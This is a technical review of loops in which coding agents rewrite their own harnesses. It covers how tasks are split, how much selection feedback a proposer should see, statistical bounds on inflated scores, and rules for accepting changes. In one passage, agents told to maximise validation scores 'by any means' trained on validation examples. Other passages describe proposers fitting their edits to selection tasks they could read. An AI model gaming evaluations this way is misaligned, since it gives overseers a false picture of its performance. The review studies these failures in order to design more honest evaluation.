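VERSE, a system from Wang and colleagues that rewrites a coding agent's harness, takes its tasks from SWE-rebench, a pool of GitHub issues in the SWE-bench format that receives new tasks every month. The 110 proposal tasks and 50 selection tasks come from releases between January 2025 and February 2026, and 108 test tasks come from the March 2026 release. All of these tasks are in Python. Another 107 test tasks come from the July 2026 release. Only 20 of those are in Python, and the rest are in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript.

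A run has six rounds. In each, the proposer writes three candidates, with up to 60 turns for each. The system compares them on up to 12 proposal tasks, and the candidate with the most net fixes becomes the starting point for the next round. That candidate also attempts the 50 selection tasks. If its result on a task differs from the previous version's, the system reruns the task and counts the change only if it happens again. After the last round, the two versions with the best selection scores attempt the selection tasks once more, and the one with the higher average becomes the final agent.

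The system uses results on the proposal tasks to choose which version to build on in each round, and results on the selection tasks to choose the final version to return. A change that helps only on the proposal tasks can influence every later round. The system can undo it only at the end, by picking a version from before the change.

### Testing drafts before submission

A proposer that only reads records learns only in the next round whether an edit worked. VERSE lets it find out sooner by running drafts on proposal tasks. In the simplest form of this check, the proposer runs one task with its draft, reads the result and the record of the attempt, and then revises or submits the draft. The check reveals nothing about the selection tasks because it uses only tasks the proposer may already read.

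The full system has three tools for this purpose. One runs a draft on up to three tasks and counts a task as fixed only if the draft passes it twice. Another replays a recorded failure to see whether it happens again. The third removes or replaces a single step of a failed attempt and replays the rest to test whether that step caused the failure. The proposer has a shared budget of 24 experiments per round, and it may submit a draft even if the draft failed every check.

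Wang and colleagues tried the simple check with a fixed proposer and with one that could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. The table gives accuracy on the 108 test tasks, where the initial harness scored 34.0%.

| Proposer | Draft checks | Version chosen on selection tasks | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Fixed | Yes | 39.8% | 37.7% |
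| Rewrites itself | No | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Rewrites itself | Yes | 41.0% | 41.0% |

For the fixed proposer, the checks changed the chosen version's score by 0.6 points, which is less than the measurement error. For the self-rewriting proposer, the gap is 9 points, but some of that is noise. Without checks, none of its versions beat the initial harness on the selection tasks, so the system returned that harness, and the 31.8% is a second measurement of the same agent that had scored 34.0%. It is fairer to say that the self-rewriting proposer gained nothing without checks and about 7 points with them. Each row comes from a single run, and another run could give quite different results.

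A larger experiment added the full set of VERSE tools to four published harness optimizers. When the proposer could also rewrite itself, the tools raised accuracy by 0.6 to 10.3 points in all 16 comparisons, which covered the four optimizers, two test sets, and both the chosen and the last version. The best chosen version scored 42.3% on the Python test tasks and 37.7% on the newer tasks, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the best unmodified optimizers. When the proposer was fixed, the same tools lowered accuracy in 8 of the 16 comparisons, so draft checks alone are not a reliable improvement.

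One possible reason, based on the logs, is that fixed proposers almost always tested their drafts only on tasks the agent was failing. Only 2 of their 89 draft evaluations included a task the agent already solved, compared with 34 of 81 for the self-rewriting proposers. Tests on failing tasks alone cannot show whether an edit broke tasks the agent already solved, which happened often. Over 18 runs, submitted edits fixed 148 selection tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that happened again on a rerun.

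Most drafts also failed to fix any of the failing tasks they were aimed at; only 17 of 170 draft evaluations found such a fix. Checking drafts on proposal tasks reveals this with little compute, since these checks accounted for 2% to 7% of the rollouts in a run. But passing a check only shows that a draft works on a task the proposer was looking at, so the selection tasks are still needed to judge whether it helps elsewhere.

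### Does the selection group choose better versions?

A system without a selection group could keep its last version. VERSE uses selection tasks to choose a version, and on the 108 Python test tasks, the chosen version matched or beat the last one in 15 of 18 runs. It was ahead by as much as 6.8 points and never behind by more than 1.6.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in four of the 15 runs the chosen version was also the last version, so their scores had to match. In the 14 runs where the versions differed, the chosen one scored higher nine times, the same twice and lower three times. On average, it scored about 2 points higher.

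Selection did not help on the newer tasks in five languages. Wang and colleagues report both scores for 12 runs, and the two versions differed in nine of them. In those nine, the chosen version scored higher in two, the same in one and lower in six, and averaged about 1 point lower. Many of these differences are within the noise, but the reversal is plausible because all 50 selection tasks were in Python and gave little evidence of how a change would affect work in Rust or Go.

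### Other fixed splits

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is an environment in which a coding agent improves another agent's code. Most of the agents it improves answer questions or use tools rather than write software. VeRO enforces the split through the coding agent's tools. A dataset viewer blocks access to the test tasks, every edit is automatically saved as a Git version, and a gated evaluation tool fetches a saved version, runs it and deducts the run from a fixed budget. The version with the best validation score becomes the final agent, and the test tasks run only at the start and the end.

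The best configuration raised the average score over five benchmarks from 50% to 61%, but only three of the benchmarks had separate proposal, selection and test tasks. GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions, had 50 proposal tasks and 87 selection tasks but no separate test tasks, so the final agent was chosen and scored on the same tasks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had 98 proposal tasks and 100 test tasks but no selection tasks, so the final agent was chosen using tasks the proposer had read. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this way risks overfitting.

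Their one experiment with a coding agent did not split its tasks. It used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, both to improve the agent and to report the result. The best of three runs solved 33 tasks, up from 27. Luck and fitting to these tasks could both have contributed to the six-task gain.

Fully separating proposal tasks from selection tasks did not make small sets of selection tasks reliable either. In one run on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 92% on the 60 selection tasks, but it did not improve similarly on the 486 test tasks and fell on the proposal tasks.

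*OmniHarness-RSI* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2026) gives the selection tasks more influence in a system that answers questions about videos with sound. The system uses about 40% of each dataset for proposals, 10% for selection and 50% for testing. The proposer picks a recurring failure and assembles a trial set of proposal questions, including some related ones that the agent already answers correctly. It tries several revisions on this set and submits one candidate. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it beats the incumbent's number of correct answers on the selection questions by a preset margin. The search ends after ten rounds or three rejections in a row, whichever comes first. Unlike in VERSE, a candidate that does badly on the selection tasks never becomes the basis for later work.

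With this method, accuracy rose by 5.3 to 7.4 points on the selection questions of three datasets and by 6.2 to 8.9 points on the test questions. For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran a general-purpose proposer with the same split. Across two agents and three datasets, it raised selection accuracy by an average of 2.2 points but test accuracy by only 0.3. In the worst case, selection accuracy rose by 2.8 points while test accuracy fell by 4.1. The reported percentages are consistent with a selection group of 108 questions, so the 2.8-point gain would be only three questions. Accuracy on the proposal questions fell in the same run, so luck is a better explanation than fitting.

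*Hyperagents*, the extension of DGM, used a separate validation set for only some tasks. When agents predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, or graded mathematics solutions, their validation scores determined the choice of parents. The stated reason is that agents that imitate human judgements are more likely to overfit. The coding experiments, following the original DGM, had no validation set, and neither did the experiments on training simulated robots. Both used training scores to choose parents.

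The lack of a validation set seems to have done little harm in coding. Over five runs, the median score rose by 20.0 points on the training tasks from the Polyglot benchmark (from 14.0% to 34.0%) and by 18.3 points on the full benchmark (from 8.4% to 26.7%). The full benchmark includes the training tasks, so the gain on unseen tasks was probably a little smaller.

| System and type of work | What the proposer sees | What selects | What measures the result |
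|---|---|---|---|
| VERSE: coding | Records of 110 proposal tasks and a short summary of selection results | Proposal tasks within a round, 50 selection tasks at the end | 108 later Python tasks and 107 newer tasks in five languages |
| VeRO: mostly questions and tool use | Records of 46 to 100 proposal tasks | Selection tasks, or proposal tasks for GPQA | Test tasks, or selection tasks for GAIA |
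| OmniHarness-RSI: video and audio | Records of 40% of the dataset | Another 10%, in every round | The remaining 50%, and other datasets |
| *Hyperagents*: paper review | Earlier agents and their evaluation results | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
| *Hyperagents*: coding | Earlier agents and their evaluation results | Training tasks | Full benchmark, mostly unseen tasks |

### Cross-fitting

A fixed split leaves some information unused. In VERSE, the proposer never learns from the details of failures on the 50 selection tasks, and the 110 proposal tasks are not used in the final choice. Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, uses every item for both fitting and evaluation, but never evaluates a model on items it was fitted to. It divides the data into groups A and B, fits one model to A and evaluates it on B, then fits another to B and evaluates it on A.

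*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to search agents, which answer questions by looking up documents. Training changes the language model's weights but not the harness. One model, the question generator, reads source documents and writes questions with answers. A second model, the solver, trains on these questions and then attempts new ones five times each. The generator's reward favours questions that are hard but not impossible, and depends on how many of the five attempts match the generator's own answer. One match earns 1 point, and each further match reduces the reward by 0.25, down to zero for five. No matches also earn zero.

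The generator's answers can be wrong. If the solver trains on a wrong answer from a document, it may repeat the mistake on a later question about the same document. The two models then agree, and the generator can earn a reward for an error. Chen and colleagues measured this with false agreement, the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer. A separate model checked the answers against the source documents, and its results had no effect on training.

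The CrossFit method divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on questions from each. Each extra solver then scores new questions from the other group. The main solver still trains on all the questions, so the division changes only the feedback that the generator receives.

Under ordinary feedback, false agreement rose from less than 0.5% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. With CrossFit, the third-round rates were 3.0% and 3.7%. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was also higher with CrossFit, at 48.8% versus 40.0% for the smaller model and 51.2% versus 42.8% for the larger.

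Chen and colleagues also tried verifying each question by having the same model answer it six more times, but this reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%. Changing the judge's training data reduced it further.

CrossFit assumes that the two solvers do not make the same mistakes for other reasons. Both solvers start from the same language model, so they can share errors from its original training, and documents in different groups can contain the same misinformation. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only the principle of exclusion, not the mathematical guarantees that cross-fitting can offer in statistics.

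A loop that rewrites a harness could use cross-fitting by running two searches. One would read failures on group A and select on group B, and the other would do the reverse. But the developer needs a single agent at the end, and the two winners are hard to compare because their scores come from different tasks. Merging their edits produces an agent that has learned from both groups, so neither group provides a fair test of it. Swapping the groups' roles within one search has the same flaw, since edits inspired by group A would still be in the harness when it is scored on group A. CrossFit avoids the problem because nobody has to select its main solver. A coding loop that used cross-fitting would still need separate tasks to evaluate the combined agent.

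### Keeping related tasks on one side

Chen and colleagues also tested whether to divide the data by question or by document. They used 3,000 saved questions and varied only the scoring solver's training data. With ordinary feedback, false agreement was 5.8% for the smaller model and 7.3% for the larger. Dividing the questions at random lowered it only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions about the same document fell on both sides. Keeping all the questions about each document on the same side lowered it to 0.4% and 0.1%. A separate solver trained on all the data gave 5.8% and 6.9%, so a second judge helped little without excluding data from its training.

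In coding benchmarks, the repository plays a similar role to the document. Issues from one repository share a directory layout, test command and conventions. A selection group that contains Django tasks will therefore favour a rule that works only for Django's test command.

DGM's 60 basic tasks are awkward to divide between proposal feedback and selection because 35 come from Django and 25 from Sphinx. A random split would put tasks from both repositories in each set, while a split by repository would leave only one project for feedback and one for selection.

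VERSE keeps repositories apart only where it measures the final result. Its 108 Python test tasks share no repository with the other two groups, but the proposal and selection tasks come from the same pool, and at least one repository appears in both. An edit that suits that repository could therefore raise the selection score. The test tasks would expose the edit as unhelpful, but only after the loop had chosen it. (Three of the 107 newer test tasks come from this repository too.)

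Whether related tasks must stay together depends on where the agent will work. A company that wants an agent for its own three repositories benefits from rules specific to them, and it can reasonably use other issues from the same repositories for selection. For an agent meant for unfamiliar projects, all tasks from a repository must go to either proposal feedback or selection. The selection score is then less precise, because 50 tasks from five repositories provide less information about performance on new repositories than 50 tasks from 50 repositories would.

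The size of the effect in coding is uncertain. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers carried over from the related questions. Unit tests are usually a more accurate check than a model's own answers, so mixing repositories could do much less harm.

### Rotating and newly released tasks

A fixed group of selection tasks also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each round's results influence what the proposer tries next and later candidates come to depend on those tasks. *RRSI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a loop proposes and selects on the same tasks and each round's candidates depend on earlier measurements of them. Changing the selection tasks between rounds limits this dependence.

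Some systems change the tasks that the proposer learns from. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), one model both solves tasks and edits its own harness. Each batch of tasks comes from five benchmarks in different fields, so a trick that suits one benchmark is less useful. Xu also keeps some tasks strictly held out and tests the result on five further benchmarks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) trains the model's weights as well as editing its harness, and builds each new set of search tasks from those the agent has not yet solved. This directs effort to hard problems, but selection still needs a separate group of tasks, because even an unchanged agent would solve a few of the failed tasks on a second attempt.

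A system can refresh its selection group with newly released tasks. It could score the incumbent and the candidate on this month's SWE-rebench release, then give those tasks to the proposer and wait for the next release. The proposer could not have read the selection tasks before writing the candidate, because they would not yet have existed. The language model also cannot have memorised issues that appeared after its training ended.

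This design requires enough fresh tasks for every round. Giving each of VERSE's six rounds 50 fresh tasks would take 300, which its pool of 593 could provide. DGM would need 4,800 to use 60 fresh tasks in each of its 80 iterations. The two SWE-rebench releases that VERSE uses for testing contained 110 and 111 tasks. New tasks also need screening. Wang and colleagues excluded two tasks from one release and four from the other because the official solution failed in their test environment.

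Scores from different releases are not directly comparable, either. VERSE's initial harness solved 34.0% of the March test tasks and 27.4% of the July ones. The score dropped because the mix of languages changed. In July, the harness solved about 37% of the 20 Python tasks but only 25% of the rest. Comparing a candidate's July score with the incumbent's March score would have made an unchanged agent look 6.6 points worse. The incumbent therefore has to attempt every new group of tasks too, which doubles the number of selection rollouts when there is one candidate per round.

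Fresh tasks also remove lock-in, and Hu and Tang's small experiment suggested that lock-in gives some protection against harmful edits. A loop with rotating tasks may therefore need a stricter acceptance rule than one with a fixed selection group.

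## How much may the proposer learn from selection results?

A proposer can usually learn whether the loop accepted its last change, and probably the score too, without making the selection tasks much less reliable. Letting it read the tasks, or records of attempts at them, is much riskier. When little information reaches the proposer, a mathematical bound limits how far the selection score can overstate performance. In an experiment on video agents, proposers that could read the selection questions made changes that carried over less well to new questions.

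### Six levels of feedback

After scoring a candidate on the selection tasks, a loop can return any of the following to the proposer, from the least revealing to the most:

1. Nothing.
2. The decision to accept or reject the candidate.
3. A rounded score, for example to the nearest 10%.
4. The exact score.
5. A list of the tasks that the candidate fixed and broke.
6. Full traces, with the text of each task, the agent's actions and the test results.

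More detailed selection results are more useful to the proposer. From a decision, it can learn whether to build on an idea, and from a score, it can also estimate how much the idea helped. With a list of results for each task, it can distinguish an edit that had no effect from one that fixed five tasks and broke five others. It can learn why an edit failed only from traces, but it can also use them to write a fix for those particular tasks.

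### Why a self-improving agent cannot work in silence

In a self-improving agent, the version that passes selection writes the next proposal, so selection decisions influence later proposals even if the loop never reports them. Suppose the agent adds a rule for retrying failed commands, and the loop keeps this version because it did well on the selection tasks. The agent that writes the next proposal then has the retry rule, which it would lack if the loop had rejected the change. The agent can also discover the decision by reading its own source code, which it has to do anyway to make edits.

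This inheritance carries no more information about the selection tasks than the decisions do. Wang and colleagues prove this for the version of VERSE whose proposer rewrites itself. Everything the proposer writes for itself depends only on the proposal tasks, random seeds and the feedback it has received, so limiting the feedback also limits what it can pass on about the selection tasks, however long its notes become.

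Selection results can give the proposer more information when the loop keeps an archive than when it keeps a single incumbent. If a loop tests one candidate per iteration and either keeps or discards it, 80 iterations produce 80 yes-or-no decisions, or 80 bits. If the loop instead uses selection scores to choose each parent from a growing archive, as DGM does, there are up to 80! possible sequences of parents, or about 395 bits.

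A loop can avoid inheritance only by generating all its candidates before selecting any, but then it cannot build on versions that did well on the selection tasks.

### A bound from counting bits

Suppose that a developer finishes an agent without consulting the selection tasks and then scores it on $n$ of them, drawn at random. The agent would solve a share $p$ of all such tasks and solves a share $\hat{p}$ of these. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score is too high by more than $\varepsilon$:

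$$\Pr(\hat{p} - p > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose that up to $b$ bits of information about the selection tasks can influence which agent the loop returns, including through the final choice. These bits can form at most $2^b$ different messages. With the proposal tasks and random seeds held fixed, each message leads to one final agent, so there are at most $2^b$ possible final agents. In principle, someone could list them all before drawing the selection tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The chance that any agent on the list scores more than $\varepsilon$ too high is at most $2^b e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

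$$\hat{p} - p \le \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a version of an argument by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a study of what happens when analysts keep returning to the same data. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limits in percentage points are:

| Selection tasks | 0 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.3 | 41.1 |
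| 500 | 5.5 | 13.0 |

The 20-bit column describes a loop that tests one candidate in each of 20 rounds and returns only the decision from each. With no feedback, 50 tasks give a limit of 17.3 points. Each bit of feedback requires about 12 more tasks to keep that limit, so 20 bits require 281 tasks in total.

By the same formula, the limit rises with the level of feedback. The next table assumes 50 selection tasks and six rounds with one candidate each. In the first row, the loop picks the best of the six at the end, which takes 2.6 bits.

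| Feedback after each round | Bits per round | Limit after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22 points |
| Accept or reject | 1 | 27 points |
| Score to the nearest 10% | 3.5 | 42 points |
| Exact score | 5.7 | 52 points |
| Tasks fixed and broken | Up to 79 | No useful limit |
| Full traces | Many thousands | No useful limit |

A list can carry 79 bits because each of the 50 tasks can be fixed, broken or unchanged. Even one such list raises the limit to 76 points.

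### Why the bound is pessimistic

Real loops overstate their progress by much less than the bound allows. In Hu and Tang's experiments, each generation either replaced the incumbent with one of four candidates or left it unchanged, so 20 generations could pass about 46 bits to the proposer. With 256 selection items, the bound allows an overstatement of 26 points, but the average overstatement was between 1 and 5 points.

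One reason is that the derivation adds up the chances of error for all possible final agents as if their errors never coincided. Successive versions of an agent tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same tasks, so a long list of them has fewer separate chances of a misleading score than its length suggests.

Counting every sequence of decisions also makes the limit higher than necessary when most proposals fail. A loop that stops after three acceptances or 20 rounds, whichever comes first, has at most 1,351 possible histories, or 10.4 bits instead of 20. This lowers the limit for 50 tasks from 41 to 32 points.

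The bound covers the worst possible use of the information. To reach it, a proposer would have to use a series of selection decisions to write code that does unusually well on tasks the proposer has never seen, and editing a general coding harness is a poor way to do that.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests a related explanation, that successful strategies in machine learning are simple enough to describe briefly. The experiments used Claude Opus agents that did not modify themselves. These agents developed models for eight datasets, covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling, and received a validation score for each attempt. Another agent summarised the strategy behind each new best model in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent received only this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model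 came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it.

In another set of runs, the agents saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, they matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw exact scores, as measured on held-out data. This is good evidence that a proposer can make progress with one bit per attempt. However, most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so a reported improvement was usually real. One bit based on 50 coding tasks would be much noisier.

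The bound also becomes useful with thousands of examples. For the five classification datasets, Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, which gives about 14 million possible histories, or 24 bits. A refined version put the validation score within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the true accuracy, and the observed differences were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst check many ideas against one holdout set. The analyst may study a separate training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. In a self-improving agent, the training set would be the proposal tasks and the holdout set would be the selection tasks. The algorithm would treat each candidate as follows:

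1. Compute the candidate's average score on the proposal tasks and on the selection tasks.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, blurred with random noise, return the score on the proposal tasks.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, return the score on the selection tasks with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering once the budget is used up.

The proposer already knows its score on the proposal tasks, so it learns from a result below the threshold only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any single holdout item has little effect on the probability of any answer.

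Until the budget runs out, every answer is close to the true average with high probability, however the analyst chooses its queries. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit can grow only roughly with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later mechanism that returns only yes-or-no answers.

Dwork and colleagues showed why such protection can matter by simulating an analyst working with random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the holdout set. Thresholdout prevented this error. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes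 were weakly related to the label, Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

Coding benchmarks are too small for the formal guarantee. With the constants in the proof, answering 20 queries to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of five requires about 5.7 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for practical use, and their simulations used a much looser setting with a threshold of 4 points.

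Even that threshold is too tight for small sets of tasks. If an agent solves 30% of tasks, the difference between its scores on 110 proposal tasks and 50 selection tasks will have a standard deviation of about 8 points by chance alone. With a 4-point threshold, more than half of the queries would therefore count against the budget even if no candidate had overfitted.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If the scores are exact, a team can easily cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score at least 50%, and combining them by majority vote. After 1,000 submissions on 4,000 yes-or-no labels, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new data.

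The Ladder prevents this by reporting only clear improvements. For a self-improving agent, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points, and record the incumbent's score.
2. Score a new candidate on the selection tasks.
3. If it beats the recorded score by more than the step size, record and report its score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, report the old score again.

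With 5-point steps, a score can improve only about 20 times before it reaches 100%. Every other answer repeats the previous one, so a complete history needs to record only which submissions improved the score and their rounded results. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the same kind of bound.

With a suitable step size, the reported best score after $k$ submissions is, with high probability, within an error of order

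$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true best. With exact scores, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder therefore tolerates far more submissions, but halving its guaranteed error takes roughly eight times as many tasks. It also guarantees only the accuracy of the best score and gives no estimate for rejected candidates.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version that has no fixed step size and instead requires an improvement of more than one standard error. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings barely changed. They note that an analyst who uses the holdout set only to check for clear improvements is in effect already following the Ladder. A self-improvement loop does much the same if it requires a margin of improvement before accepting a candidate and returns only its decisions.

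The guarantee applies to one sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If branches of an archive keep separate best scores on the same selection tasks, they resemble separate accounts, so ten branches could need ten times as many tasks as one branch.

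### What changes when the analyst is a language model

The proofs behind Thresholdout and the Ladder allow for an arbitrarily clever analyst, so using a language model as the proposer does not by itself invalidate them. But they require that the holdout data influence the analyst only through the mechanism's answers. A language model that reads a selection task can write a rule to fit it before receiving any score, and no restriction on the scores would prevent this.

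Bertran and colleagues observed a blatant form of this when they gave their agents direct access to validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. They also shrank some validation sets or added wrong labels, which rewarded memorisation. The agents often trained their models on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The instructions encouraged this behaviour, so the experiment shows what agents can do with full access but not how often they would do it unprompted.

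The gains from overfitting also disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a description of up to 128 tokens. A test that flagged any checkpoint whose validation result the agent couldn't reproduce caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A similar test might expose some forms of fitting in a coding agent, but rebuilding a harness and rerunning it on the selection tasks would be expensive.

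Language models may also have memorized the selection tasks during their original training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this would bypass any limit on feedback. They think it had little effect in their experiments, partly because their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best models, but they recommend using datasets collected after the model's training ended. The risk is greater with public GitHub issues. A model that has memorized an issue and its solution may be able to reproduce both from a short task identifier.

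### An experiment with three levels of feedback

The most direct evidence on how feedback affects fitting comes from agents that answer questions about videos. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the harness of a smaller vision-language model, whose parameters stayed fixed. They kept the loop the same and varied only what the proposer could see:

- "Blindfolded" proposers saw whether the agent had answered each selection question correctly, along with counts of video frames and tool calls.
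- "Trace" proposers also saw the questions, the answer options and records of the agent's attempts.
- "Multimodal" proposers also saw frames from the videos.

All the questions came from LongVideoBench, a benchmark that often asks about specific moments in long videos. Lin and colleagues used 33%, 50% or 75% of the questions for selection and the rest for testing. They ran each combination of feedback and split three times, for 27 runs and 2,430 candidates in total.

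The average difference between selection and test accuracy rose from 2.0 points for Blindfolded proposers to 3.2 for Multimodal ones. Harnesses written by people who had not seen the selection questions showed no such difference.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much of a harness's advantage on the selection questions carried over to test questions. With Blindfolded feedback, a harness that scored 10 points higher than another on the selection questions scored an average of 5.4 points higher on the test questions. The average test advantage was 3.5 points with Trace feedback and 3.0 with Multimodal feedback. Noise accounted for about 15% of the variation in selection scores in every condition, while the share due to fitting rose from 31% to 56%.

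The fitting was also visible in the code. Proposers that could read the questions quoted them in their harnesses more often than chance would explain, while blindfolded proposers did not. Most of the quotes were in comments about the cases behind a design. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but these show that the proposers were taking particular selection questions into account. An automatic filter already rejected code that contained large lookup tables or used video and question identifiers, so the fitting must have been subtler than storing answers.

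Hiding the questions also seems to have produced better agents. In the runs that used 33% of the questions for selection, the chosen harnesses scored about 71% on the selection questions under both Blindfolded and Multimodal feedback. On the test questions, the Blindfolded harnesses scored 66.9% and the Multimodal harnesses scored 65.4%. The 1.5-point difference comes from three runs per condition and is a little less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The Blindfolded harnesses still scored 4.3 points lower on the test questions than on the selection questions, partly because of the winner's curse.

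These results show a weakness of ranking feedback by bits alone. With 446 selection questions, a Blindfolded proposer could receive up to 446 bits about each candidate, far too many for the bound to give a useful limit. Yet most of the loss in transferable progress came when proposers gained access to the questions and traces. Being able to connect a result to the content of a task seems to matter more than the number of results a proposer receives. Lin and colleagues did not test feedback limited to an overall score or a decision, so it is unclear how much fitting came from seeing the result for each question.

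Selection results can mislead a proposer even when they don't reveal the questions. In one run, a candidate that used more video frames happened to lose by ten questions. The proposer wrote in its notes that frame count was "MINED OUT", and the best harness in that run never used more than 16 frames. In another run with the same settings, a similar change won by ten questions, and later versions kept adding frames. Across 12 runs, the best harnesses averaged 67.6% on test questions in runs that expanded the number of frames and 64.9% in runs that stayed near 16. A more precise score would not have prevented the mistake, because the proposer treated a noisy result as final.

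Coding agents may respond differently to these kinds of feedback. A question about a moment in a video reveals a lot about which frames the agent needs to see. A GitHub issue may reveal less about how to change a general coding harness, beyond the conventions of the issue's repository.

### Naming the selection tasks that changed

VERSE, which improves coding agents, returns more than a score but much less than full traces. After each round, its proposer receives:

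- the accuracy on the 50 selection tasks in every round so far
- the identifiers of up to 30 tasks whose results changed, and whether each change happened again on a rerun
- how often the harness code raised errors, with the two most frequent error messages.

If the summary leaves out task text and traces, it reveals about as much as a list of the tasks fixed and broken, so the bit-counting bound gives no useful limit on inflation.

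The summary gives the proposer evidence that it cannot get from the proposal tasks, whose traces it has already read. If an edit fixes several proposal tasks but breaks as many selection tasks as it fixes, it is probably too narrow. Half of all the changes on selection tasks did not recur in the reruns, so without reruns the proposer would spend much of its effort explaining noise.

Wang and colleagues gave the summary to every proposer they tested, so it remains unknown whether the final agents would have been better or worse if the proposers had received only a score.

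Giving the proposer only the number of tasks fixed and the number broken would probably provide much of the same benefit as listing their names. With 50 tasks, there are 1,326 possible pairs of numbers, so a pair conveys at most 10.4 bits, compared with up to 79 for a list of names. The proposer could still tell that an edit had fixed eight tasks and broken seven, but not whether the same task kept breaking from one round to the next.

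If tracking individual tasks proves useful, a loop can give them meaningless labels such as "task 17", as Lin and colleagues do in their full system. SWE-bench identifiers usually contain the repository name and pull request number, from which a model can identify the project and perhaps recall the solution. Error messages need similar care because they can include file paths or fragments of a task's code. An error type and a line number in the harness would often be enough to fix the bug.

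## How much evidence should a change need before the agent adopts it?

An acceptance rule decides whether to adopt a candidate based on its results on the selection tasks. A lenient rule adopts changes that scored well by luck, while a strict one rejects real improvements because there are too few tasks to confirm them. The strictest rules can limit the chance of making any false adoption during a run, but they need hundreds or thousands of tasks to detect a gain of a few points. With only a few dozen tasks, they mostly prevent the agent from changing, which did not help in Hu and Tang's experiments.

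### Counting fixed and broken tasks

When the incumbent and the candidate attempt the same selection tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solves help to decide which is better. A task that only the candidate solves is a win, and one that only the incumbent solves is a loss.

Greedy acceptance ("keep if better"), the most lenient rule in common use, adopts any candidate that has more wins than losses against the incumbent. If the two are identical, wins and losses are equally likely, so the rule adopts the candidate almost half the time. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the exact probability as $(1-\pi)/2$, where $\pi$ is the chance of a tie.

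Choosing among several candidates makes false adoptions more likely. Suppose four candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and luck affects each of the five versions' scores independently. Ignoring ties, the incumbent scores best only 20% of the time, so a rule that keeps any better-scoring candidate replaces it 80% of the time.

A loop can guard against this by choosing the best candidate on one half of the selection tasks and adopting it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The luck that made it the winner on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so in the same example the chance of replacement falls from 80% to about 50%. However, each comparison is noisier because it uses only half the tasks. A related rule, a variant of the one in the Self-Harness system, requires a gain on at least one half and no decline on either. According to the calculation in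 *Masked Erosion*, this rule adopts an identical copy of the incumbent at most a third of the time.

McNemar's test asks for more than a lead. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each task where they differ is at best a fair coin toss. With $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the test calculates the chance that fair tosses would produce at least this many wins:

$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(W+L, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\right]$$

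The usual threshold is 5%, meaning that a change with no effect would produce a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. Such a change is equally likely to win or lose each comparison, so it would get four wins and no losses with probability 1/16 (6.3%), which is too high. Five wins and no losses are enough, at 1/32 (3.1%). If there is one loss, the change needs seven wins.

The 5% limit holds only for a single candidate, on fresh tasks, with the number of tasks fixed beforehand. Testing the best of four useless candidates can raise the chance of a false adoption to as much as 20%. Checking the result after every task and stopping as soon as it looks favourable also raises that chance, even though stopping early would avoid running the remaining tasks when the result is already clear after 20.

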